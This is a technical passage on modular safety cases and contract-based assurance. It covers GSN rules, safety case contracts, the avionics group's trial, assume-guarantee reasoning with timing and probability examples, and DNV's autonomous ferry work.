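Software can check a modular argument only if the rules for writing it are precise. Denney and Pai (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, suggest that the informality of notations such as GSN has held back automation. They based AdvoCATE, the tool they built at NASA's Ames Research Center, on formal definitions of argument structures, partly to make badly formed arguments less likely.

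Formal rules for modular GSN have to cover two properties. A well-formed argument uses only permitted elements and links. In a well-scoped one, each reference goes to a module that is visible from where the author makes it. To write the standard's main rules in this way, let *x* → *y* mean that a link runs from element *x* to element *y*. Let *m*(*x*) be the module that contains *x*, and *p*(*M*) the larger module that directly contains module *M*, or the whole safety case if there is none. If *x* is an away element, let *r*(*x*) be the original it refers to. An ordinary module, as opposed to a contract module, then has to meet these conditions:

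- No chain of links *x* → … → *x* leads from a goal back to itself, including through other modules.
- If *x* is an away element, there is no *y* such that *x* → *y*.
- For every away element *x*, the original *r*(*x*) exists, is public and has the same text as *x*.
- For every away element *x*, either *p*(*m*(*r*(*x*))) = *p*(*m*(*x*)) or *p*(*m*(*r*(*x*))) = *m*(*x*).

The first condition rules out circular arguments. Under the second, TopLevelArg could not contain a test report attached to the away goal for function B, because the support for that claim belongs in FnBArg. Contract modules are an exception because they exist to connect a goal in one module to its support in others.

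The condition on matching text can catch a claim that has been weakened. Suppose someone changes "Function B is acceptably safe" in FnBArg to "Function B is acceptably safe below 10,000 metres". TopLevelArg still contains the old wording, so the tool reports a mismatch. If they put the altitude limit in a separate context element instead, the goal's text stays the same and the check misses the change.

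Under the last condition, a module can refer to its neighbours and to modules directly inside it, but not to anything further down. SCSC gives the example of a System module beside a Software module that contains an Applications module. System's author can't refer directly to a goal in Applications. Software's author first has to publish the goal in Software's interface, and the away goal in System then names Software as its source. If authors could refer to modules further down, a supplier who rearranged the inside of its module could break other companies' arguments.

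Checking for circular arguments is harder when companies hide the arguments inside their modules. Neither Kelly's interface nor version 3's requires the author to state which public goal depends on which away goal. Two modules that legitimately support each other could therefore look the same from outside as two that argue in a circle. To tell them apart, the companies would have to disclose those dependencies or let someone they both trust examine the full arguments.

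A well-formed argument can still be wrong, because none of these conditions concerns what the text means. For example, a claim's context may limit it to doors of 80 kilograms. A tool would still accept a reference to that claim from the safety case for a 120-kilogram door, as long as the identifiers and wording matched. Someone still has to compare the two contexts and record the result in a safety case contract.

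## Recording a contract between two modules

Kelly sets out three steps for joining, or "composing", two modules:

1. Match the goals. Check whether module B addresses any goal that needs support in module A, and whether A addresses any goal that needs support in B.
2. Check consistency. If any goals match, compare the context and evidence in the two interfaces for contradictions.
3. Resolve the cross-references. Where either module refers to a goal, context or solution in the other, confirm that the original exists.

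In the garage door example, the installer's module has a goal needing support, I1: "The door reverses before it injures anyone beneath it." The motor manufacturer's module contains the same claim as a public goal, M1, so the goals match. But the manufacturer tested doors of up to 80 kilograms and this one weighs 120, so the modules fail the second step. The manufacturer then repeats the tests with doors of up to 150 kilograms, which solves the problem. The motor can reverse in time only if the spring carries most of the door's weight, so M1 relies on an away goal, I2, in the installer's module: "The spring balances the door." The third step is to confirm that the installer's module contains I2.

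The engineers then record what they have agreed. Kelly proposes a table for this, which would look roughly as follows for the door:

| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participant modules | Installation, Motor |
| Goals matched | Installation requires I1; M1 in Motor addresses it |
| Context held to be consistent | Door weighs 120 kg (Installation); tests cover doors up to 150 kg (Motor) |
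| Evidence held to be consistent | Spring measurements (Installation); force tests (Motor) |
| Cross-references resolved | Motor's away goal refers to I2 in Installation |

The record is mainly useful when something changes. If the manufacturer rewrites its argument or replaces its tests, the engineers compare the new module with the contract. The installer's argument can stay as it is if the new module still supports M1 and its context and evidence don't conflict with the installer's.

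In this example each module supports the other. Kelly allows this because the two references may belong to separate branches of the argument. I1 relies on M1, M1 relies on I2, and I2 relies on measurements of the spring, so the chain ends in evidence. The argument would be circular if the installer supported I2 by arguing that the motor stops any unbalanced door, because M1 and I2 would then depend on each other.

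A match can also be partial, with several modules together supporting one goal. Kelly suggests joining two modules first and then joining the result to the next, in any order. The third module should be compared with the combination, not just with each of the others. For example, if a power supply can deliver 100 watts and two pieces of equipment each need 60, any two of the three modules are consistent, but all three together are not, because the equipment needs 120 watts in total.

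Kelly admits that the consistency check is "easily stated but in reality hard to satisfy". One difficulty is that engineers study the same equipment in different ways. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can fail and works out the consequences, while a fault tree starts from a hazard and works back to its causes. A valve that sticks open could appear in both. If its failure rate is once in 100,000 hours in one module's analysis and once in a million hours in the other's fault tree, the modules contradict each other even though their goals match. Models can also conflict. The system engineers may, for example, list five outside events that make the software change mode, while the software team's model includes only four.

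### What the avionics group found

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies including BAE Systems, began a trial of modular safety cases on an aircraft system in 2006, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. The group wrote a modular case for the software of a mission computer while the aircraft project continued with a conventional one, so the project did not depend on the trial. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, describes the problems the group had with Kelly's method.

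The contract table had columns for the two matched goals but nowhere to explain why one supported the other. That explanation could be complicated and could need its own context and assumptions. The engineers were also unsure what the table was supposed to cover. Because the table was separate from the GSN diagrams, the diagrams didn't show which contracts existed.

In Kelly's original notation, an author who didn't know which module would support a goal marked it as undeveloped with a hollow diamond. A reader couldn't tell whether another module was meant to support the goal or its own author hadn't finished it. The diamond also stayed after the engineers had agreed a contract, so the diagram still showed no link to the supporting module.

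The alternative, a module reference, made the link visible but fixed the supporting module, and so the supplier, from the start. In a second paper on the trial, Fenn and colleagues object to away goals for the same reason.

The group also decided that only a module's owner should be able to change whether a goal is public or private, though someone integrating the safety case may need to look at the module's private goals and ask for one to be made public. The group suggested marking public goals that no other module uses, because engineers can ignore these when they work out how far a change will spread.

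### Writing the contract as a module

The group solved this by writing each contract in GSN as a small, separate module. The goal that needs support refers to the contract, and the contract refers to the goal that provides the support. If the supporting module changes, engineers can revise the contract without changing the module that relies on it. The current GSN standard includes a contract reference and a "to be supported by contract" marker for this purpose.

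The group's example concerns several applications that run on one computing platform. The Applications module needs the claim "Architecture prevents undesired communications between applications", named No_Undesired_Comms. The Architecture module offers a claim named Partitioning, and a contract named Contract {Z} connects the two. Its contents are as follows:

| Element | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
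| Away goal No_Undesired_Comms | Applications | The claim that needs support, at the top of the contract |
| Collection of context for that goal | Applications | Context attached to the goal itself or inherited from the goals above it |
| Strategy | Written for the contract | The reasoning that leads from one claim to the other |
| Justification | Written for the contract | Why Partitioning is enough, within the context of No_Undesired_Comms |
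| Away goal Partitioning | Architecture | The claim that provides the support |
| Collection of context for that goal | Architecture | Context attached to the goal or inherited from above, and any limits set further down |

The strategy goes between the two goals. Here it might be to argue that applications in separate partitions can exchange data only through channels that the platform defines. Kelly's table had no space for this strategy, which is the part a reviewer would most want to question.

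For No_Undesired_Comms, the contract's author gathers the context attached to the goal and to everything above it. For Partitioning, the author also has to look below the goal, because a limit on a supporting claim can narrow the goal itself. In the Architecture module, a context element called Limited_Partitions restricts part of the argument to partitions p and q, so Partitioning holds only for those two, even though its wording doesn't mention them. The manufacturer's note about 80-kilogram doors was the same kind of limit.

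Suppose fuel gauging runs in partition p, navigation in q and a maintenance log in r. Contract {Z} can then support the claim that fuel gauging and navigation don't disturb each other, but not any claim about the log. The engineers could extend the platform's evidence to cover r, or restrict No_Undesired_Comms to the first two applications and argue about the log in some other way. They can't just match the two goals by their titles and assume that "applications" means all three.

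The rule against developing an away goal (adding support beneath it) has an exception for contract modules. In Contract {Z}, the exception applies only to No_Undesired_Comms, whose original has no support in its own module, so the contract may provide it. The other goal, Partitioning, already has support in the Architecture module, so the contract may not add more.

In the above notation for well-formed arguments, if *x* is an away goal and *x* → *y* is a "supported by" link, then the module *m*(*x*) must be a contract module and the original goal *r*(*x*) must be one that needs support. Once a contract supports *r*(*x*), the author of that goal's home module must not also develop the goal there.

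### Making two contexts fit

Fenn and colleagues found it "extremely problematic" to agree that the contexts of two modules were consistent. The easiest way would be to show that the contexts are the same, but modules from different teams and fields almost never have the same context. For example, the Architecture module may refer to operating system modes. The Applications module probably won't mention them, because its authors may not know they exist, but that difference doesn't make the contract invalid.

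Fenn and colleagues set two conditions instead of looking for matching contexts. First, the supporting claim must satisfy the claim it supports, in that claim's context. Second, the two contexts must be able to hold at the same time, or the combined argument is unsound.

A contract can easily meet the second condition without meeting the first. Suppose an application has to work from 0 to 50°C, and the platform's partitioning argument holds from −10 to 40°C. The contexts don't contradict each other, because both hold at 20°C. But the application also has to work at 45°C, which the platform's argument doesn't cover. If that argument held only from −20 to −5°C, no temperature would satisfy both contexts, and the contract would fail both conditions.

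The contract's author needs to take the same care when one module states a condition that the other doesn't mention. For example, if the platform's claim holds only in the operating system's normal mode, the contract's author has to find out whether the applications ever run in another mode. The Applications module won't contain the answer if its authors never considered modes, so someone who knows both modules has to provide it.

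The group said in its paper that context needed more work. Six years later, Fenn (2013) still called it "the heart of the challenge" in *Transferable Safety*. Checklists help only up to a point, because the context that causes trouble is often something the original designer thought too obvious to write down, given that everyone on that project worked the same way. She also asks whether too much context might be as bad as too little. This worry seems reasonable, since an important limit is easy to miss in a list of several hundred unimportant ones.

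Her example is a software component that engineers have tested on one aircraft and want to use on a variant with the same functional requirements. The variant may have a different compiler, a faster processor or a different policy for scheduling programs. For each difference, the engineers have to decide which of the old evidence still applies. A review of the source code might remain valid after a change of processor, but measurements of the program's running time would not.

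Differences between regulators are harder still, because two modules can use the same words for different things. Fenn compares the British military standard 00-56 with civil aviation guidance. Both require engineers to judge an accident's severity and decide how much assurance the measures against it need. Under the military standard, engineers assess every accident sequence and can count anything that makes a hazard less likely to lead to an accident. Under the civil guidance, they consider the expected accident and can reduce the assurance required for a cause only because of independent systems. The civil guidance also applies the assurance level to the whole item of equipment, while the military standard applies it only to the functions that reduce the risk.

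A contract that matched "developed to the required assurance level" on both sides could therefore join two different claims. Kelly's separate module for translating between standards is one solution, but somebody first has to notice that a translation is needed. Fenn reports that Britain did not accept the direct transfer of American safety certification for aircraft, and that addressing safety can cost more than a project saves by buying an existing product.

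She also points out that the group designed its modules for a narrower purpose than reuse. The modules describe the gap a component would leave in one particular system, so that engineers can tell whether a changed component still fits. Reusing the component in a different safety case requires a description of the component itself, including conditions that did not matter in the first system.

### The Modular Software Safety Case process

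The group turned its method into the Modular Software Safety Case process and published a description in 2012. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, summarises its eight steps. Engineers first predict how the product will change during its life. They then choose the software design and the safety case architecture together, write the modules and integrate them. When a change comes, they assess its impact, revise the affected modules and integrate them again. The last step is to appraise the safety case.

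The process divides the software into blocks, each with its own safety case module. For each block, engineers write dependency-guarantee relationships, each of which states something the block guarantees and everything that guarantee depends on. A dependency-guarantee contract matches a dependency of one block with a guarantee of another.

These contracts are about the design rather than the safety argument. A dependency-guarantee contract might record that one program sends a value that another needs. A safety case contract would connect the claims about those two programs and explain why one claim supports the other. Engineers can use the dependency-guarantee contract as context for the argument.

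Jaradat and colleagues applied the main steps to a system that estimates the fuel level in Scania trucks. One block estimates the fuel level, and another turns on a warning when the level falls below 7% of the tank's capacity. The warning block guarantees to send the right signal if four dependencies hold:

- it receives the fuel estimate;
- its input port is available;
- its output port is available;
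- the estimation block is correctly configured.

The estimation block guarantees an estimate if it receives the sensor reading, its output port is available and it is correctly configured. The contract between the two blocks matches this guarantee to the warning block's need for an estimate. It also records that they use consistent ports and the same data format.

The contract settles one dependency but brings in those of the estimation block. Five conditions remain: the sensor reading, the three ports and the configuration. Other blocks have to guarantee these, and their guarantees will have dependencies too. Fenn and colleagues call this a "daisy chain". The chain has to end in evidence or in facts about the environment, and a single missing link removes the support for every guarantee that depends on it.

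The guarantee in this example is that the estimation block provides a value in the right format, not that the value is accurate. The truck has a separate safety requirement that the gauge must not differ from the true volume by more than 5%, but the worked example does not address it. Without a further guarantee about accuracy, an estimate of half a tank could meet every entry in the contract while the tank was nearly empty.

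According to Fenn and colleagues, a module about one part of a system often contains claims only about what that part guarantees, not about safety. Whoever integrates the modules makes the safety argument. This suits suppliers, who can describe their product's guarantees and dependencies without knowing who will buy it or which hazards the finished system will have. The main contractor does the integration, and so most of the reasoning about safety.

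### Where changes cross the contracts

The process is supposed to keep a change within one block, but Jaradat and colleagues found that its guidance gave little detail on how to assess a change's impact. They proposed labelling each piece of evidence with its version and the versions of everything used to produce it. If the code moves from version 3.2 to 3.3, engineers can search for tests that used the older code. They did this by hand and left automation for later.

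To try it out, the researchers imagined that Scania wanted to display how far a truck could travel before running out of fuel. To make room for the new function without changing the time and memory budgets, the engineers would merge the warning program into the estimation program. The warning block's entire safety case module would then have to merge with another. The engineers would also have to revise two decomposed requirements, the argument about internal interfaces, and the two sets of results that supported that argument. The researchers list effects in three of the example's five safety case modules. The estimation block's module would presumably change too, since it has to absorb the argument about warnings.

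The engineers had predicted this change, but the contract between the two blocks did nothing to limit its effects, because the change removed the boundary the contract covered. This is only weak evidence against the process as a whole, since the researchers kept the architecture simple for the example. But it shows why the first step is to predict changes, and why the engineers have to use those predictions when they choose the blocks.

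Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues point out in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems* that contracts between two modules usually can't capture every dependency, because a chain of dependencies can run through several modules. Their example is an aircraft braking system that has to respond to the pedals within 10 milliseconds. Its contract assumes delays of at most 4 milliseconds in the control unit, 4 in the hydraulics, 0.1 in communication and 1 in the emergency mode, which add up to 9.1.

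A separate contract covers the control unit's 4 milliseconds and assumes that the program scheduling policy causes no delay. The contract for the whole braking system doesn't mention scheduling, so an engineer who changed the policy and checked only this contract would find nothing wrong, even though the change could make the brakes too slow. To catch the problem, the engineer would have to follow the chain down to the control unit's contract.

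The researchers derived these contracts from a fault tree, but had to add assumptions about the processor platform and the compiler because the tree didn't include them. They conclude that nobody can show in general that a contract is complete. Engineers can only check it against a particular reference, such as a failure analysis, which may itself be incomplete. They can still use an incomplete contract to identify the properties that probably matter when something changes, though they will often have to repeat the timing analysis anyway.

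### Evidence on the cost of rework

The main economic argument for this approach is that it should make later changes cheaper. Fenn and colleagues report that an analysis within the group's member companies found that the cost of recertifying all but the most trivial changes depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size and complexity of the change instead. Fenn and colleagues give no figures for either relationship, and they call the expected saving an "assertion".

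The trial could have produced better evidence, because the group had a modular safety case and a conventional one for the same software and could have compared the hours needed to put the same change through both. Neither of its 2007 papers reports such a comparison. At that stage the group said it had shown that a modular safety case was feasible for this kind of system, but its process for handling changes was still immature. Jaradat and colleagues identify which parts of the truck's safety case a change would affect, but don't estimate how much work it would take to revise them. No measured figures on rework have turned up from other sources either, though companies may well have unpublished ones.

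The extra work comes earlier and is easier to predict. Engineers have to find the dependencies, write the contracts and keep them up to date, and suppliers have to disclose enough for others to judge whether their claims fit. Fenn and colleagues expect the method to be most worthwhile on large, complex systems. On a small system, even the full cost of recertifying a change may be too low to justify the effort. They also think the group, which had to work from an existing design in the trial, would have gained more by identifying dependencies early in the design, when it could still have changed the software to suit the safety case.

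Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel(SACM)*, write that industry's uptake of modular safety cases "has been slow", although the group had shown how to use them on real systems. They propose expressing the modules and the links between them in SACM, a standard data model that lets different tools exchange safety cases. That could make contracts easier to store and share, but engineers would still have to decide whether the modules' contexts are compatible.

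## Checking that the contracts fit together by assume-guarantee reasoning

The avionics group's safety case contracts record in words why a claim in one module supports a claim in another. An assume-guarantee contract describes a component with a pair (*A*, *G*), which means that the component guarantees *G* whenever its environment satisfies the assumptions *A*. The environment is everything outside the component, including the other components. If engineers write these contracts precisely enough, they can calculate whether the components fit together.

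Assume-guarantee reasoning comes from program verification. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, credit it to Cliff Jones, who in 1983 published the rely-guarantee method for programs that run in parallel and share data. Each program has a rely condition, which limits how other programs may interfere with it, and a guarantee condition, which limits how it may interfere with them. Before Jones's method, programmers specified a program by what must be true when it starts and what will be true when it ends.

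*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007), written for the European project SPEEDS, extended contracts from programs to whole engineered systems. Its contracts can also cover timing, dependability and physical processes that change continuously. A later monograph by Benveniste and colleagues, *Contracts for System Design*, derived the rules from a much more abstract notion of a contract, so the same rules apply to several kinds of contract.

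### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A behaviour is one complete history of a system, such as the load on the data bus and the age of every sensor reading throughout a flight. An assumption is the set of behaviours in which the environment meets the component's needs, and a guarantee is the set in which the guaranteed property holds. The component, *M*, is the set of behaviours it allows. Two components together allow only the behaviours that both allow, so their combination is the intersection of their sets.

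| Notion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: *M* satisfies (*A*, *G*) | *M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G* | Whenever the assumptions hold, so does the guarantee. |
| Saturation | Replace *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A* | The guarantee becomes "*G* holds or the assumptions don't". |
| Refinement: (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*), both saturated | *A* ⊆ *A*′ and *G*′ ⊆ *G* | The first contract accepts every environment that the second accepts, and guarantees at least as much. |
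| Composition of (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂), both saturated | Guarantee: *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂. Assumption: (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) | Both guarantees hold. The environment has to meet both assumptions in every behaviour that the two guarantees leave possible. |

Suppose a sensor's contract guarantees that its readings reach the controller at most 20 milliseconds old, assuming the bus load is at most 60%. A flight with a load of 65% and readings 300 milliseconds old doesn't breach this contract, because the assumption is false. Saturation writes this exception into the guarantee, which becomes "readings are at most 20 milliseconds old, or the load exceeds 60%". The same sensors satisfy the contract as before. Engineers need to saturate contracts before combining them, because if they intersected the original guarantees, they would conclude that the readings are at most 20 milliseconds old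 at any load.

Refinement shows when one component can replace another. A sensor whose readings are at most 15 milliseconds old at loads of up to 70% can replace the first sensor, because it assumes less and guarantees more. A sensor whose readings are at most 10 milliseconds old, but only at loads of up to 50%, cannot replace it, because it guarantees nothing at a load of 55%.

### A worked timing example

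Suppose a control system has three parts, each from a different supplier:

- The platform keeps the bus load at or below 55%, with no assumptions.
- The sensor delivers readings at most 20 milliseconds old if the load is at most 60%.
- The controller acts within 50 milliseconds of receiving a reading if readings are at most 25 milliseconds old.

The customer wants to know how much time can pass between the sensor taking a reading and the controller acting on it. The argument has five steps:

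1. The load is at most 55%, so it is at most 60%. This discharges the sensor's assumption.
2. The readings are therefore at most 20 milliseconds old when they arrive.
3. Readings at most 20 milliseconds old are also at most 25 milliseconds old. This discharges the controller's assumption.
4. The controller therefore acts within 50 milliseconds of receiving a reading.
5. The total is at most 20 + 50 = 70 milliseconds.

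The total uses the sensor's guarantee of 20 milliseconds. Using the controller's assumption of 25 milliseconds instead would give a bound of 75 milliseconds, which is valid but looser than necessary.

The composition formula leads to the same result. The sensor's contract makes an assumption about the load, and the controller's makes one about the age of the readings. Whenever the load is at most 60%, the sensor guarantees that no reading is older than 20 milliseconds, which satisfies the controller's assumption. The pair therefore only needs its environment to keep the load at or below 60%. The term ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) removes from the combined assumption whatever the components already do for each other.

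Now suppose the customer adds another application, and the platform's supplier can only guarantee a load of at most 65%. The first step fails because the load may exceed 60%. The argument no longer supports the 70-millisecond total, although the sensor's and controller's contracts are as sound as before.

The system might still be fast enough. The readings might be only 21 milliseconds old at the higher load, but no contract covers that case. If the sensor's supplier tests it at 65% and can guarantee 24 milliseconds, the controller's assumption holds again and the total becomes 74. If the supplier can only guarantee 28, the third step fails, and the controller's supplier has to do more work too.

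### Circular assumptions

In the timing example, the sensor relies on the platform and the controller relies on the sensor. The reasoning is harder when two components rely on each other. Suppose each of two components guarantees that its output is 0 if the other's output is 0. Discharging each assumption with the other component's guarantee would not prove that both outputs are 0, because both could be 1. Both assumptions would then be false, so neither component would breach its contract.

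The composition formula avoids this mistake. If the outputs can only be 0 or 1, the combined guarantee allows both to be 0 or both to be 1, and the combined assumption is that they aren't both 1. Only the two components set these outputs, so the environment can't ensure that this assumption holds.

Circular reasoning can be sound if it proceeds step by step through time. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) used this approach in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* to prove safety properties of networks of programs that exchange messages, by induction on the number of messages sent. Abadi and Lamport illustrate the principle with two processes whose outputs both start at 0 and that repeatedly copy each other's output. They use a stronger form of contract, in which the guarantee must hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

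The proof is by induction. Both outputs start at 0. If both have been 0 up to step *n*, both assumptions have held up to step *n*, so both guarantees still hold at step *n* + 1. Both outputs therefore stay at 0. If one component, or both at once, switched to 1, it would breach its contract, because its assumption had held at every earlier step. An ordinary contract is too weak for this proof because, as Abadi and Lamport point out, a component can break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if the environment breaks the assumption later.

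The method works for safety properties, which in this technical sense are properties that can fail only at some particular moment, such as "the output stays at 0". It fails for liveness properties, such as "the output eventually becomes 1". The two copying processes also satisfy contracts under which each output eventually becomes 1 if the other does, yet both outputs stay at 0 forever. The induction works by ruling out a first moment at which either process breaks its guarantee, and here there is no such moment. This is a good reason to write deadlines into contracts. Replacing "the controller eventually acts" with "the controller acts within 50 milliseconds" gives a property that can fail at a definite moment.

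Induction could repair the earlier circular argument about the computer's memory and its cooling fan. The engineers could show that the memory is sound at the start, that the software runs the fan correctly as long as the memory has been sound so far, and that the memory stays sound for another second as long as the fan has run correctly so far. Because GSN doesn't allow loops, they would have to write this as a single argument that the memory stays sound and the fan runs correctly.

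*On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several established rules, though sound, cannot prove some true statements about a pair of components, mostly statements about liveness. A property may therefore be true even if engineers can't prove it from the contracts with these rules.

### Contracts for components that fail

The contracts so far describe components working as intended. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, a report for NASA, points out that certification also has to show that a system can't go badly wrong when some of its components fail. His example is Concorde's tyres. In normal use they affect the rest of the aircraft through the load on the wheels and the heat they give off after take-off. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, and no description of the normal interface would include that.

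Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form. He limits his proposal to software components on a shared platform in a given aircraft, and requires partitioning, so that a failed component can affect the others only by supplying bad data or performing its function incorrectly. Each component needs assumptions and guarantees for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For example, a thrust reverser may normally use data from the engine controller, but it must also respond safely if the data stops or becomes corrupt. It may still have to assume that the engine doesn't go out of control, which the engine controller's own certification should establish anyway.

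The engineers then have to establish three properties:

- Safe function: the component does its job safely under every combination of faults that its specification covers.
- True guarantees: under the same faults, it still meets at least one of its normal or abnormal guarantees.
- Controlled failure: a fault in one component doesn't cause a worse fault in another.

For controlled failure, Rushby puts the guarantees on numbered levels, with normal operation at level 0 and worse conditions at higher numbers. Suppose a component has internal faults of level *i*, and every component it interacts with delivers guarantees at level *i* or better. It must then deliver a guarantee at level *i* or better itself. In the timing example, the levels might look like this:

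| Level | Sensor | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Readings are at most 20 ms old. | It acts within 50 ms. |
| 1 | Every older reading has a warning flag. | It moves to a safe position within 100 ms of a flag. |

Now suppose the designers make the controller repeatedly request a fresh reading whenever it receives a flag. The requests increase the bus load, more readings arrive late, and eventually some flags are lost too. A level 1 fault in the sensor has led to something worse, which Rushby calls a "domino effect". He warns about a similar problem with acknowledgements. A component that waits for another to confirm receipt of a message may wait forever if the other has failed, so he advises against letting one component control another's progress.

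Rushby only outlined his proposal, and he left the mathematics of abnormal contracts to later work. For ordinary circular reasoning, he had already used a proof checker to verify that a rule by K. L. McMillan was sound. In his slides *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby still says it is infeasible to guarantee critical properties by modular reasoning alone. He distinguishes unexpected interactions through a route nobody had considered from unexpected behaviour along a known route. Partitioning can control the first kind but not the second, so engineers depend on their abnormal contracts to anticipate the second.

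### Turning contracts into a safety case

Contracts can determine the structure of a safety case as well as the design of the system. *Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2019) presents a method for vehicles, which manufacturers may sell in hundreds of thousands of configurations. Its example is the fuel display in Scania trucks. If the display shows more fuel than is left, the truck may run out in traffic, and the driver loses power steering when the engine stops.

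They prove that a whole system satisfies its contract if three conditions hold:

1. Every basic component satisfies its own contract.
2. The links between contracts are complete and contain no loops. Each assumption needs a link to a guarantee of a neighbouring component or to an assumption of the larger component that contains it.
3. Every link is valid, meaning that the first statement logically implies the second.

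Software can check the second condition because it concerns only the pattern of links. The first depends on evidence about each component, and the third depends on proof or expert judgement. The ban on loops excludes all circular reasoning, including the kind that induction can justify, so engineers with an argument of that kind have to restate it without the loop.

Nešić and colleagues then give rules that turn the contracts into a GSN argument. The later version of the method (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) produces the arguments and evidence for a family of products without analysing each variant. The engineers argue about each component and link once, then select the components and links that a particular truck needs.

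McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, adopt this theory almost unchanged but simplify the safety case. They work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other equipment. Their safety case has one module for each component and one for each link between contracts. They call these links refinements, although each connects two individual statements, not two whole contracts. They draw the links as contract modules in GSN.

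Applied to the timing example, their method gives eight modules:

| Module | What it argues | If the load rises to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The load is at most 55%. | Revise |
| Sensor | If the load is at most 60%, readings are at most 20 ms old. | Unchanged |
| Controller | If readings are at most 25 ms old, it acts within 50 ms. | Unchanged |
| Whole system | If readings are at most 20 ms old and the controller acts within 50 ms, the total is at most 70 ms. | Unchanged |
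| Link from platform to sensor | 55% is within the sensor's limit of 60%. | Fails |
| Link from sensor to controller | 20 ms is within the controller's limit of 25 ms. | Unchanged |
| Link from sensor to whole system | 20 ms meets the system's assumption. | Unchanged |
| Link from controller to whole system | 50 ms meets the system's assumption. | Unchanged |

Nešić and colleagues let a component's guarantee support the system's guarantee directly. McGeorge and Glomsrud use the last two links instead, with an assumption between them, so that the system's module doesn't mention any particular component. If the customer buys a different controller that also acts within 50 milliseconds, the engineers replace the controller's module and re-examine its links, but the system's module stays the same.

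The two methods also differ in what the people who write the modules need to know. Nešić and colleagues' argument patterns refer to the definitions and theorems of contract theory, which McGeorge and Glomsrud consider a serious obstacle for most engineers. In McGeorge and Glomsrud's version, specialists analyse the contracts separately and the safety case cites the result as evidence. A sensor engineer only has to argue from the sensor's assumption to its guarantee. This makes each module simpler, but a crucial part of the reasoning is in the specialists' analysis, which most of the people writing modules can't check. McGeorge and Glomsrud base their claim that engineers will find this easier on their experience in industry, and don't report a comparison of the two methods.

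### An autonomous ferry

DNV developed its method while working on an autonomous passenger ferry. The team first tried to write a single safety case for the ferry's navigation. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that this was impractical because the argument needed too many elements with too many dependencies between them, and the companies involved didn't necessarily want to show each other all the details.

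Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, describe the modular version. It covers one function, avoiding collisions during the crossing, in which the ferry follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed. The contracts are roughly as follows:

| Component | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
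| Ferry | Assumptions about the environment, not yet identified | It keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles. |
| Motion planner | The route and safe distance are valid; data about obstacles and the ferry is accurate enough; the positioning system carries out commands accurately enough. | It takes responsibility for the ferry's guarantee, and its next command keeps the ferry safe. |
| Situational awareness | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at that location. | Data about obstacles and the ferry is accurate enough. |
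| Positioning system | It receives a command. | It moves the ferry to the commanded state accurately enough. |
| Person or system in charge | None listed | The route and safe distance are valid. |

To find the assumptions, the team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. They asked how the planner's commands could be unsafe. The planner might send no command, order too high or too low a speed, or give a wrong position or heading. They then looked for causes. If a wrong speed could result from poor data about another boat, accurate data became an assumption of the planner and a guarantee of the situational awareness component.

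The table, read literally, contains a loop. The planner can keep the ferry safe only if the positioning system carries out its commands, and the positioning system can do that only if it receives commands from the planner. Nešić and colleagues' second condition would exclude this loop. The engineers could justify it by step-by-step reasoning if they showed that the planner's next command is safe as long as the positioning system has carried out the earlier ones.

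The larger gap is that the contracts require data and movements to be within an agreed accuracy but give no figures. If the planner needs to know a boat's position to within 5 metres and the situational awareness component is accurate only to within 8, nobody can find the conflict until the contracts include both figures.

Glomsrud and colleagues intended to test the planner in simulation, using its assumptions to choose the test conditions and its guarantee to judge the results. They leave three questions to further research: how to choose enough tests, how to define a pass, and how to show that the simulator resembles the planner's real environment. They report no test results, so the ferry example shows how to derive contracts but not how well the evidence supports them.

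McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) use the same structure to look for risks. For each contract, engineers ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions are true. For each link, they ask whether the supporting statement could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. They can start with the part that worries them most, which on the ferry was autonomous navigation. The positioning system is very complex, but it already had its own assurance and a proven record, so the team could treat it as a single component.

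### Guarantees with a small chance of failure

Tests rarely show that a guarantee always holds. Suppose the probability that the bus load exceeds 60% during a flight is at most 0.001, and the probability that the load stays within the limit but a reading arrives late anyway is at most 0.002. Every flight with a late reading falls under one of these two cases, so the probability of a late reading is at most 0.003. In symbols:

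P(¬*G*) ≤ P(¬*A*) + P(*A* ∩ ¬*G*) ≤ 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003

This bound holds whether or not the two kinds of failure are related. It can overstate the risk, because it counts every overloaded flight as a failure even if the readings arrive on time. The bound also grows with each contract. If an argument depends on 50 contracts and each can fail with probability 0.001, the bound for the whole argument is 0.05, or one flight in 20.

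Engineers often multiply failure probabilities to get much smaller figures. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, they might calculate that both fail on one flight in a million. This is valid only if the failures are independent, so that one sensor is no more likely to fail when the other has. If a single software fault causes all the failures in both sensors, they fail together on one flight in 1,000, a thousand times as often as calculated. Ariane 5's two inertial reference units failed together because of a shared software fault.

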